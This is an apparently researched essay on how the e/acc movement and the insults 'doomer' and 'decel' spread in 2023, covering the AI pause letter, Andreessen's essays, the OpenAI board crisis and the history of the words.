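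The closest thing to a response from the e/acc founders' circle is *AI open letter debate, "pausers", and what we're all scared of* (2023), an episode of the podcast Moment of Zen released on 1 April. The podcast had hosted the e/acc founders three weeks earlier. In the April episode, AI company founders Anton Troynikov (Chroma) and Flo Crivello (Lindy) argued against the letter, and Nathan Labenz, who had also taken part in the e/acc episode, supported it. One segment is titled "Luddites/'Pausers' are on the wrong side of history". Others cover whether GPT-4 was still dangerous, what the speakers feared from AI, and whether pausing was as risky as not pausing.

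"Pausers" refers to what people wanted and "doomers" to what they supposedly believed. The podcast's choice of word suggests that no single insult was standard yet. The episode also has a segment on how Troynikov and Crivello differed, so the letter's opponents were not united even in a debate between three people from the same industry.

Forum threads asking what e/acc was are a poor guide to the letter's effect. The LessWrong user who asked that spring linked to a similar question on a Reddit philosophy forum. Its ID number suggests it was posted around the end of 2022, so people were already curious about the movement before the letter. A reply on LessWrong, from someone who wondered why people were adding "e/acc" to their profiles, refers to Twitter as X, so it was written in July 2023 or later, months after the letter.

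Marc Andreessen did not publish "Why AI Will Save the World," his 7,000-word answer to fears about AI, until June 2023. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023).

### Why experts signed

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signatories why they had signed. They wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course on data science and AI. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people, mostly in late April and early May. People without time for an interview could fill in one of two short forms. Participants included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company executives, and the interviewees lived on five continents.

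Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Most also did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted to say so publicly. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone can lose to competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators. Others wanted ordinary people to pay attention.

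They mostly feared things that people could already do with AI or soon would. They mentioned political manipulation, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of poorly paid content moderators, an issue very close to what Gebru and her co-authors had accused the letter of neglecting. He also called releasing systems nobody understood "just bad engineering", and imagined railway companies doing the same.

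A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity. But every participant was excited about some part of AI, such as drug discovery or better access to education. They wanted some kind of regulation, though several worried about obstructing research.

The sample is small and, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, biased. About three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and the method favored academics, who usually have public email addresses. The interviews also took place after a month of attacks on the letter, when some signatories may have wanted to distance themselves from its more dramatic passages. The results can't be used to estimate what share of all the signatories feared extinction, but they show that a substantial number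 of early, expert signatories had other reasons for signing. Public statements from the time are consistent with this. Marcus wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many who signed worried at least as much about short-term risks, and that he did not think language models were close to human-level intelligence.

In his talk with Ng, LeCun said that only a few people really feared sudden extinction, and that other signatories were "much more reasonable" and had concerns he shared. In its original sense, "doomer" suits Yudkowsky, who refused to sign, far better than Vardi, who signed. Opponents could stretch the word to cover anyone who wanted AI to slow down, including every signatory, but it would no longer describe what those people believed. The word was not always an insult. The journalist Casey Newton used "doomer-ism" in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*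 when summarizing Bender's criticism of the letter, and then supported the pause.

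## How did the label spread between April and December 2023?

In the summer of 2023 well-known investors began adding "e/acc" to their profiles. By December The New York Times had profiled the movement and a member of the US cabinet had rebuked it. Much of the national attention came after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November and accelerationists blamed effective altruists. By then the pause letter was almost eight months old, and few people writing about e/acc mentioned it.

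| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May | Leaders of the main AI labs sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 6 June | Marc Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World" |
| 28 July | A news report describes "e/acc" in the profiles of Andreessen and other tech leaders |
| 16 October | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| 17–22 November | OpenAI fires Altman and takes him back |
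| 1 December | Forbes identifies Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon |
| 10 December | The New York Times profiles the movement |
| 14 December | A report describes European founders wearing the label |

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause or any other specific measure. The statement mattered mainly because of who signed it. Nobody from OpenAI had signed the pause letter when it came out, but Altman signed this statement, as did leaders of Anthropic and DeepMind and senior executives from Google and Microsoft. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told the US Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm.

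Some critics of the pause letter had suspected OpenAI's rivals of wanting time to catch up, but that could hardly be true of OpenAI's own chief executive. It was now more plausible that the big labs were courting governments in the hope of rules that would protect them from competitors, a complaint that The New Atlantis attributes to "some onlookers".

Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote that essay for the magazine's winter 2024 issue, is one of the few authors to discuss e/acc and the pause letter together. She treated the letter and the extinction statement as two signs of the same change. In the past, she argued, technologists had defended their inventions against a nervous public, as when programmers fought American export controls on encryption. Now they were warning about their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm, and effective accelerationists found this "strange and disheartening".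 Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender would have disputed the claim that AI had not yet done demonstrable harm. Asparouhova was describing a mood, and she gave no example of anyone who took up the label because of the letter.

### Andreessen's June essay

A week after the statement, on 6 June, Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He described AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He considered developing it a moral obligation because he expected it to augment human intelligence, which helps with almost everything people care about.

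Andreessen then went through five fears about AI and dismissed four of them. He argued that AI would not cause mass unemployment, because cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, which creates jobs making those things. It would not cause crippling inequality, because a company earns the most by selling to everyone. He thought people who worried about hate speech and misinformation were asking for censorship. He called the fear of extinction a "category error", because evolution shaped animals to compete for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code and, in his view, no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

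This does not really answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared an AI that was indifferent to people, not one that hated them. A chess program is not alive either, but it can still defeat its opponent.

Andreessen accepted only the fifth fear, that AI would help criminals and hostile governments. He replied that existing laws covered such crimes and that defenders could use AI too. His greatest worry was that China would win the race to develop AI.

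He also questioned his opponents' motives. He used a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition to divide supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and gave the example of the big banks, which he said grew larger under the rules introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. He put professional AI safety researchers among the bootleggers because they were "paid to be doomers". Andreessen had a financial interest in opposing regulation himself, since his firm invested in AI companies. He called the AI risk movement a cult, and he applied "doomer" even to people worried about jobs or misinformation.

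Andreessen did not name the pause letter. His examples of what the Baptists wanted ranged from a ban on AI development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", a hostile summary of Yudkowsky's article. He left out the six-month pause, which far more people had supported. SiliconANGLE (2023) did mention calls to pause AI development when it reported on the essay that evening.

Andreessen's stated reason for writing was the "freakout" in Washington that Shin reported. This fits Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement better than the March letter, but all three came during the same few months of alarm, and he may not have distinguished between them.

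### Investors put "e/acc" in their profiles

Andreessen had not used the label in his essay. The label spread through profiles on Twitter, which became X in July. On 28 July Business Insider reported that tech leaders were adding "e/acc" to their profiles and that Andreessen had embraced the idea. In September The Irish Times called e/acc the tech elite's latest obscure philosophy and named two apparent supporters, Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. The newspaper did not mention the pause letter, but it warned that a billionaire's idea of a better future might not suit a worker who had lost a job to AI.

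Martin Shkreli, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a fraud conviction, also put the label in his display name, according to Mother Jones. The New Atlantis lists several more people who took an interest in e/acc, including the software company co-founders Chris Prucha of Notion and Ciaran Lee of Intercom. Only some of the people listed used the label.

These reports show when journalists noticed the label, which may have been weeks after people adopted it. In early March, before the letter, Andreessen had asked the founders whether he was e/acc, so his profile is poor evidence that the letter persuaded him. The dates when Tan and the others changed their profiles would be more useful. Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, wrote that e/acc had been attracting major tech figures "since this summer", which would mean they arrived at least two months after the letter.

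Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer and e/acc supporter, first encountered the movement in May or June 2023, according to an interview with Dodds for The Independent article *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Pandey liked its ethical system and its grand claim that people who build AI are carrying out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". The timing would fit a reaction to the letter, but Pandey's reasons for liking e/acc were unrelated to it.

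Adding "e/acc" to a profile was a small commitment, and there was little else to join. Malcolm Collins, who campaigns for higher birth rates and was looking for allies, told Dodds that e/acc did not seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. There were some e/acc events, including a September panel that Tan co-hosted, where Beff Jezos, still anonymous, appeared on a screen as a muscular, bare-chested avatar.

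On 7 October the tech publication The Information ran a report by Margaux MacColl. Its headline began with the quotation "It's a Cult" and called e/acc "the Pro-AI Movement Taking Over Silicon Valley". Andreessen had called the movement's opponents a cult in June, and Beff Jezos repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult".

The founders of e/acc were already attacking doomers in March, although Ben's Bites, in what looks like a summary of MacColl's report, wrote that the movement had recently turned to confronting "AI doomerism". By October, those attacks probably took up more of the conversation, or more people were listening.

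### "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Nine days after MacColl's report, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), a creed of about 5,000 words, much of it in sentences that begin "We believe". He began by arguing that when a society's economy stops growing, people fight over what there is and the society eventually collapses. Growth, he wrote, can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argued that populations are shrinking in developed countries and natural resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth in the long run.

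Andreessen thought free markets were the best way to develop technology, because prices carry information that no central planner could gather. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create and the rest goes to society. He borrowed Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, in which new technology lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and their demand pays for more invention. Unlike Land, he insisted that the machine works for humans.

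He wanted to feed it as much intelligence and energy as possible. He thought people everywhere should first reach the energy use of rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. He imagined goods as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion or more that would eventually settle other planets. He also wrote that he believed in "accelerationism", which he defined as deliberately driving technological development.

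In the most notorious lines, from a short passage on AI, Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He reasoned that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so those who delay it are responsible for the additional deaths in the meantime.

This argument has some force even against a six-month pause, since a better general-purpose model might help medical researchers. But it counts only the deaths that a delay would cause. If faster development also makes a catastrophe more likely, a delay could save lives too, and one would have to estimate which effect was larger. Andreessen could ignore the lives a delay might save because he had already dismissed the risk of extinction in June, so his charge of murder depends on his comparison of AI with a toaster. Meyer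 (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked about the lives that AI might end. He also doubted that anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

Andreessen said that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. He believed that society had suffered a "demoralization campaign" against technology for six decades, and he listed twelve names for it. "Existential risk" came first, but most of the others, such as "sustainability" and "social responsibility", have no special connection to AI. He also attacked central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies and academic experts. He blamed the precautionary principle for preventing the wide use of nuclear power. This is the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. "Deceleration" appears near the end of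 his list of enemies, beside "de-growth" and "depopulation".

The manifesto does not use the label "e/acc", but Andreessen made his sympathies obvious. He ended with a list of "patron saints" for readers to study, which includes the accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Also on the list are Ada Lovelace, Adam Smith, Nick Land and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto.

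Andreessen did not mention the pause letter here either. He also left "deceleration" undefined, so journalists decided for themselves what he was against. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) presented him as opposing any pause in AI development that costs lives. 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, named regulation as his target instead. Meyer, who had listed objections to the pause letter for Fortune in March, did not mention it in October.

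404 Media saw the manifesto as a response to "emerging battle lines" over AI. It reported that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, and argued that he wanted markets to decide how people use technology because venture capitalists have the most influence there. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein objected that contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth. He called this kind of politics "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", a line Fortune (2023) later quoted. Grimes had given the founders much the same warning in March.

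Andreessen was well placed to turn these beliefs into policy. According to Axios, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him and had invited him to an AI forum on 24 October.

### The OpenAI crisis

On 6 November, hundreds of people packed a three-story San Francisco nightclub for an e/acc party, a few hours after OpenAI held a developer event several blocks away. *The Automation Race*, a reprint of Roose's New York Times profile of the movement, describes a mostly young, mostly male crowd. A banner read "Accelerate or die". Verdon's company, Extropic, co-sponsored the party, and Grimes was the DJ. She said she deeply disagreed with e/acc's ideas but wanted to encourage discussion by playing in "enemy territory".

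Eleven days later OpenAI's board fired Altman. OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit board with a duty to humanity controlled a business that needed investors. The board explained very little publicly, and two days later the exact reason was still unknown, as Lichtenberg (2023) wrote in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*.

Some of OpenAI's directors had ties to effective altruism, and under Altman OpenAI had been behaving more and more like an ordinary tech company. Accelerationists concluded that doomers on the board had fired him to stop this. About eight hours after the firing, a young AI entrepreneur named Christian Lewis called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo" on X. Andreessen posted "e/acc!" on Saturday afternoon.

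Beff Jezos wrote that this had always been the plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He predicted that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again, and advised his followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly". The investor David Sacks wanted OpenAI to reinstate Altman, replace the directors with founders and investors, and convert the nonprofit into an ordinary corporation. By 22 November, Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

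Altman was an odd hero for the movement because he had signed the extinction statement and spent much of the year warning politicians about the dangers of AI. He did not call himself e/acc, but he had pushed to sell OpenAI's products and, according to Dodds, publicly shown some interest in Beff Jezos's ideas.

The accelerationists were probably wrong about the board's motives. In February 2024 a person familiar with the directors' thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little role. The directors mainly feared that Altman was gathering power within the company and making himself impossible to supervise. Workers had accused him of dishonest and sometimes "psychologically abusive" behavior. Altman denied manipulating the board, but admitted that he had sometimes been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it.

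An anonymous source close to the directors had a motive to make them look less like doomers after such a backlash. But in March 2024 OpenAI, now under a new board, announced the findings of an outside law firm, WilmerHale, which had also concluded that the decision did not stem from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The two sides had little reason to help each other, so their agreement on this point is fairly convincing. Safety had some relevance, since directors who cannot supervise a chief executive cannot make him develop AI carefully, but that concern is very different from a plot to stop AI.

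Journalists had adopted the accelerationists' vocabulary well before these details came out. On 19 November Lichtenberg wrote that OpenAI was divided between "accelerationists" and "doomers", and that Elon Musk led the doomers. He did not mention the pause letter, the best-known evidence for putting Musk on that side. The Free Press presented the crisis as a fight for Silicon Valley's soul between effective altruists, who saw AI as a threat to humanity, and e/acc, whose supporters trusted the market.

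Two critics of the movement thought the crisis had brought it to a much larger audience. In Citation Needed, Molly White wrote that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream with Altman's firing and return. Émile Torres saw a "burst of momentum" when Altman came back, according to Truthdig. Neither offered figures, but press coverage in the following weeks fits their accounts. If they were right, some of e/acc's fame came from a mistaken story about why the board had acted.

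### Beff Jezos gets a name

On 1 December Forbes revealed that Guillaume Verdon was behind the Beff Jezos account, which then had about 50,000 followers. Verdon, a Canadian physicist, had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, an AI hardware startup, in 2022. Reporters matched details that Beff Jezos had let slip to facts about Verdon, then asked a forensic expert at the University of Colorado Denver to compare recordings of the two voices. He found that the voice was almost three million times more likely to be Verdon's than anyone else's. Forbes said it named Verdon because of his growing influence.

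Verdon confirmed that he ran the Beff Jezos account. He said he had started it to spread hope, and had stayed anonymous partly because his work was secret. He had founded Extropic at around the same time as e/acc, so the movement's most prominent voice, like Andreessen, had a financial interest in the growth of AI. He told Forbes, in a remark Studio Dirt repeated, that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of Beff Jezos was "what gets algorithmically amplified". If so, the account's tone was partly a way of getting attention.

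Losing his anonymity does not seem to have hurt Verdon. Soon afterward, Studio Dirt reported that his account had 67,100 followers, about a third more than Forbes had reported, though Forbes may have rounded its number down. On 29 December Verdon appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, which Amjad Masad had expected would make Yudkowsky famous.

Early in December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, mentioned the movement at a defense conference in California. She called it "effective acceleration" instead of effective accelerationism, and compared it to the old Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things". She said that approach was too dangerous: "You can't break things when you are talking about AI." In March Grimes had told the founders that accelerationism was about to come up among regulators. Now a cabinet member had brought it up, though as a warning, and e/acc had not changed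 US government policy.

In a New York Times profile published on 10 December, Kevin Roose described a movement that wanted AI to advance as fast as possible with "no guardrails or gatekeepers". The same day, the AI blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World summarized the article in *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023) for readers who might never have heard of e/acc, and said it was "a bit unclear" who led the movement.

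By December 2023 some European founders had also adopted the label. Smith (2023) joked in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?* that founders who once had pictures on X of bored apes, a fashionable series of digital collectibles, now had "e/acc" there instead. The article appeared on 14 December in Sifted, which covers European startups. Smith credited the subculture to Andreessen's manifesto, although e/acc was more than a year older, and did not mention the pause letter. Peadar Coyle, who co-founded an AI audio company in London, told him the manifesto appealed to people because there was so much "doomerism about AGI taking over the world". Coyle saw e/acc as a reaction to that and to journalists who he thought had forgotten that technology could do good.

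The Europeans disagreed about what the label meant. Arturo de Pablo, who was starting an AI company in Madrid, called the European Union's planned AI law "complete nonsense" and summed up e/acc as building new models without thinking about regulation or safety. Erik Kannike, an executive at an Estonian defense company, was promoting a local version called "eu/acc". He wanted more nuclear power and easier access to capital, but he also valued data privacy and thought the AI law would help companies by making clear how they should behave.

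## Where did "doomer" and "decel" come from, and how did memes carry them?

By the time Peadar Coyle complained about "doomerism" in December 2023, people had been arguing over the word for almost 20 years, mostly in connection with oil and the climate. "Decel" is newer. The founders of e/acc used both words before the pause letter came out, so the letter did not create them, though it may have helped popularize them.

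### "Doomer" before AI

In the late 16th century, the playwright Robert Greene called Ate, the Greek goddess of ruin, a "doomer of bad-boding fates", according to Merriam-Webster's entry for *doomer* (last updated July 2025). The word could also mean a judge, because "doom" once meant a law or a verdict. It stayed rare until 2005, when people worried about oil began using it.

The etymologist Barry Popik traced this use of "doomer" to 23 February 2005, when a member of a forum about peak oil ranked its best writers. Peak oil is the point at which world oil production starts to fall for good. In the ranking, an "optimist" expected no effects, a "moderate" expected serious effects that people would survive, and a "doomer" thought it was "all over for the human race".

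Some of these doomers chose the label themselves, and one posted that August about "Being a happy doomer". Others objected to it. In March a member told someone who had written a book and hundreds of posts to stop using the word, since nobody who thought all effort was futile would write so much. In July someone asked whether the label was itself "perilous optimism", a way to avoid thinking about a real danger. Opponents made fun of doomers. "I used to be a doomer," someone wrote on Urban Dictionary in September, "but then I remembered how to add." People later had much the same arguments about AI.

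In September 2018 users of the forum 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon, a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had given up on life. He belonged to a family of cartoons with names modeled on "boomer", and fans made playlists of slow, gloomy music to go with him. Around 2019 the word also became a common name for people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe. By then "doomer" suggested despair as much as a prediction.

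### The words reach AI

The founders' best-known early writing contains the ideas behind "doomer" and "decel", but neither word. In a tweet from 1 June 2022, preserved by Know Your Meme, Beff Jezos said e/acc was what happened when machine learning engineers had "had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be the gatekeepers of AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from that July, calls the opponents "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists".

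By early March 2023 they were using the slang freely. diyhpl.us' transcript of the Space with Marc Andreessen is rough, so individual words may be wrong, but both insults come up repeatedly. Beff Jezos first used "doomer" about himself. He said that mathematicians and physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole" and decide that nothing matters because the universe will eventually run down. This meaning is close to the despair of the 4chan cartoon and unrelated to AI.

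Later he talked about clever friends who were "doomerpilled" from reading LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The ending "-pilled" is internet slang for having converted to a belief, and comes from the red pill in the film *The Matrix*. Amjad Masad used the newer term "AGI doomerism" for a fear he dated to around 2015 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Nobody in the conversation asked what these terms meant, so people in that circle had almost certainly been using them for some time. About a week later, the podcast Moment of Zen titled one segment of its e/acc episode "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside".

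The full word "decelerationist" is also older than the dispute over AI. wiki.neonvagabond.xyz's *decelerationist*, a copy of a Wiktionary entry, quotes a 2014 book by Jason Adams about the Occupy Wall Street protests. Adams used the word as a description, not an insult, for followers of writers such as the economist E. F. Schumacher, who hoped that slower, more local ways of living would make global economic structures irrelevant.

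Émile Torres suspected in Truthdig that "decel" was also a play on "incel". Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are an online subculture of men who resent women for not wanting them. legost.in's *decel*, which draws on Wiktionary's data, gives the same origin without evidence. There is some evidence in the March 2023 Space, where Beff Jezos warned against letting "doomercel people" control search engines, social media or ChatGPT. "Doomercel" is not short for anything, so he was apparently using "-cel" as a general ending for people he despised. Torres is therefore probably right about how the founders heard the word, though the pun may have come after the abbreviation.

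### Who is a doomer, and who is a decel?

Strictly speaking, "doomer" refers to a person's beliefs and "decel" to what they want, but people have used both words much more loosely.

*What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer on AISafety.info, lists three meanings of the term. A doomer may be someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to be worth preventing, which was the view behind the statement Sam Altman signed in May 2023. The term can also mean someone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks extinction is very likely but still worth fighting. In the third sense, a doomer thinks extinction is inevitable and trying to prevent it is pointless. That sense is common in arguments about the climate, but few people are so fatalistic about AI.

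Merriam-Webster defines a "doomer" as an extreme pessimist who often believes nothing can be done, which is closest to the fatalist. This fits AI safety advocates badly, for the reason the peak-oil forum member gave in 2005. People who write open letters to governments presumably think governments can still do something.

In the Space with Grimes, bayeslord summed up Yudkowsky's message as "there's no hope" and said that Yudkowsky advised people to die with dignity. Yudkowsky had written in those terms in 2022, so "doomer" was a rude but recognizable description of him, even though he later campaigned for a worldwide ban.

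The label is much less accurate for many others. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* criticized Tristan Harris. He, Yuval Noah Harari and Aza Raskin had argued in The New York Times that social media was humanity's first contact with AI and that humanity had lost, which is a complaint about something that has already happened. In a January 2025 article that Merriam-Webster quotes, Ars Technica reported that critics had also applied "AI doomers" to prominent supporters of a California bill to regulate AI.

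Few of these people chose the name, unlike the peak-oil doomers. TechTarget found that the term was more often an insult than a label people gave themselves. Some people who worked on AI risk did use it among themselves without malice, partly because they had no other short word for the most pessimistic among them.

"Decel" covers an even odder mix of people. In the March 2023 Space, Masad described decels as typically rich and isolated from the rest of society, and blamed the World Bank and the United Nations for keeping even basic technology from poor countries. In the December 2023 article *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés explained the word as "de-growthers", people who want economies to stop growing. In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova wrote that if decels had a face in the tech industry, it would be Big Tech employees, who chase promotions instead of making history. So the word could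 apply to a researcher who fears extinction, an official who wants licenses for AI, an environmentalist who wants people to consume less, and a Google manager with no grand ambitions.

These people would agree on very little. Torres pointed out that many of those who fear extinction are longtermists, who tend to be enthusiastic about growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, worries about technological stagnation and falling populations, and he hopes that a flourishing civilization will settle space. Beff Jezos has said almost the same. Torres wrote that on a map of ideologies five feet square, e/acc and effective altruism would be about an inch apart, and researchers who study the present harms of AI would be three feet from both. MacAskill might want to slow AI, but on most other subjects he is nearly the opposite of a "decel".

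### Are there only two sides?

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) objected to this kind of sorting in general. They began with the pause letter and the critics who thought it ignored present harms, and focused mainly on the supposed split between "AI safety" and "AI ethics", not on e/acc. But their reasoning applies just as well to doomers and accelerationists.

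They argued that people disagree about many separate questions, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, whether it is undemocratic for a few companies to have so much power over it, whether there is a global race to build the most advanced systems, and whether powerful models are dangerous if anyone can download them. A person's answer to one of these does not determine their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues listed ten more groups outside their two camps, including e/acc, regulators, libertarians, open-source programmers and security professionals.

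Bristow and colleagues also worried about what happens when people come to believe in two camps. Opinions that have no necessary connection can line up into opposing blocs, which political scientists call "ideological sorting" and consider a warning sign of worse conflict. People with mixed views become harder to notice, as do "surprising validators", whose opinions carry weight because they admit that the other side is right about something. Bristow and colleagues did not measure how far this had gone, and they conceded that people's answers may be correlated.

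Politer names would have the same problem. Bristow and colleagues criticized even "long term" and "safety". They argued that calling one's own concerns "long term" implies that one is farsighted, and that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased police algorithm doesn't threaten the safety of the people it harms.

The accelerationists had answered this objection before anyone published it. They argued that people's reasons for wanting to slow technology do not matter because the result is the same. In the March 2023 Space, Beff Jezos said that deceleration and "vying for control" were "the same goal".

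He based this on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. Fitness, in biology, is an organism's success at surviving and reproducing. The founders' *Notes* give the theorem roughly as follows:

rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and variance measures how much the members of a population differ. The more they differ in fitness, the faster the average rises, because the fitter ones leave more offspring. If all are equally fit, natural selection doesn't change the average. Beff Jezos applied this to companies, products and AI models. He reasoned that people who want to control a system reduce its variance to make it predictable, which slows its improvement. On this view, a regulator, a safety researcher and a cautious manager are all decels, whatever they believe about extinction.

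He had a point about some policies. A six-month pause would have delayed new models by the same amount whether a signatory feared extinction or fraud. But other proposals, such as watermarks or research into how models work, need not slow AI much, and bayeslord supported the research. Fisher's theorem is also about reproductive success, not about what is good for people. A company can be very fit in this sense because it sells something harmful. Beff Jezos admitted that more variance brings "more potential for downside". Competition can correct most failures, but not one that killed everybody, and the two sides disagree about whether AI could do that.

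### How the label traveled

A display name on Twitter appears above everything its owner posts, so users who added "e/acc" to theirs promoted the movement with every post. Santiago Cortés reported that other users joked that the suffix was "pronouns for tech people". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared adding it to students putting their college's name in their profiles. People like to associate themselves with something that reflects well on them. Thelot also thought such labels attracted people in tech because they came with "a common enemy". Cortés identified e/acc's enemies as doomers and "safetycels", another "-cel" word, for people who want safety to come first.

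The slash made it easy to invent variations. On 8 March 2023 Grimes suggested "A/acc", for "aligned acceleration", in a tweet that had 763,300 views when Know Your Meme recorded it. In September a user jokingly proposed testing whether someone was Beff Jezos by asking them to name ten offshoots. By December Santiago Cortés had counted at least seven. Each offshoot let people disagree with the founders while repeating most of the founders' label. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer and editor, doubted that any of this helped people think, and told Santiago Cortés that they could "just have opinions on things".

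Vagueness also helped, because it left critics few precise claims to refute. In the March 2023 Space, bayeslord said that the founders had "minimized the legibility" of their ideas, which reduced their "attack surface", a computer security term for all the places where an attacker might get in. The founders had published short principles instead of 50,000-word replies to LessWrong, and trusted sympathetic readers to recognize their own beliefs in them.

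The vagueness was unintentional, according to bayeslord, who said that the founders were busy people who did not want to write at such length. They seem to have recognized its advantage later. The drawback was that supporters could fill in the gaps as they liked. The man at the 2022 meetup thought e/acc meant letting robots murder everyone, and nobody could easily prove that he had misunderstood it.

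Masad thought writers on AI risk had the opposite strategy. In the Space with Grimes, he said they produced an "enormous pile of written materials", and that newcomers who worked through it all could no longer think in any other terms. He compared this to the methods of cults.

### A flag, an energy joke and a monster

The e/acc flag of 19 June 2022 is a good example of the movement's early humor. Its designer explained that the red stood for "(the red shift of) unstoppable progress". Red shift is the stretching of light from distant galaxies as they move away. The large star represented the singularity, and the four small ones stood for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting", a jokey spelling of "posting". China's flag also has one large star and four small ones on red, which is presumably part of the joke. None of the symbols stood for an enemy, and alignment was included alongside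 technology and the market.

Beff Jezos posted a similar joke on 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. His caption described e/acc's "Christian faction" blessing the GPUs before the training of GPT-5, "circa 2025". The joke is that e/acc has grown large enough to have denominations. It flatters supporters and, again, doesn't attack anyone.

The meme of 30 January 2023 mocked people who wanted to cut energy use. One caption, "Nooooo we must reduce our energy consumption or we'll all die", gives the worrier a whining voice and no argument, and the response is a gleeful "WEEEE". Another caption promises that human ingenuity can create "a new world of abundance". The person who posted the meme called it an "E/acc shitpost" and added "I'm trying man", which sounds like a newcomer trying to copy the movement's style.

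The worrier in this meme is an environmentalist, but anyone could turn the joke against AI safety advocates by changing a few words. "Or we'll all die" suits Yudkowsky better than it suits most people who want to save energy. The meme drew far more likes than the flag, but the movement had grown in the meantime, so this is weak evidence that jokes about opponents spread better than jokes the movement made about itself.

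Beff Jezos also thought a well-known meme about large language models was defeatist. The drawing, usually called the shoggoth after a creature in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, shows a model as a monster with a small smiling mask. The monster represents the model after it has learned from vast amounts of text, and the mask represents the extra training that makes it polite. Jezos told Grimes that GPT learned from human writing, so "if you think GPT is a monster, then you think humans are a monster", and that people who shared the picture had already given up on alignment.

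Grimes replied that the person who made the meme was "incredibly optimistic" and that there had been a failure of communication. If she was right, Beff Jezos had mistaken an optimist for a doomer because of a drawing. The drawing contains no argument, so he read into it the one he expected from his opponents.

### "Memetic fitness"

The founders explained this style of posting as a way to spread their ideas. A meme, in the original sense, is an idea that spreads when people copy it, and its fitness is how well it spreads. According to diyhpl.us' transcript of the Space with Grimes, Beff Jezos admitted that many of their posts were "very shitposty". He said this was "just playing the algorithm", because ideas needed high memetic fitness to survive on a platform that amplifies some posts over others. The jokes contained serious ideas, which people could find in podcasts and long conversations.

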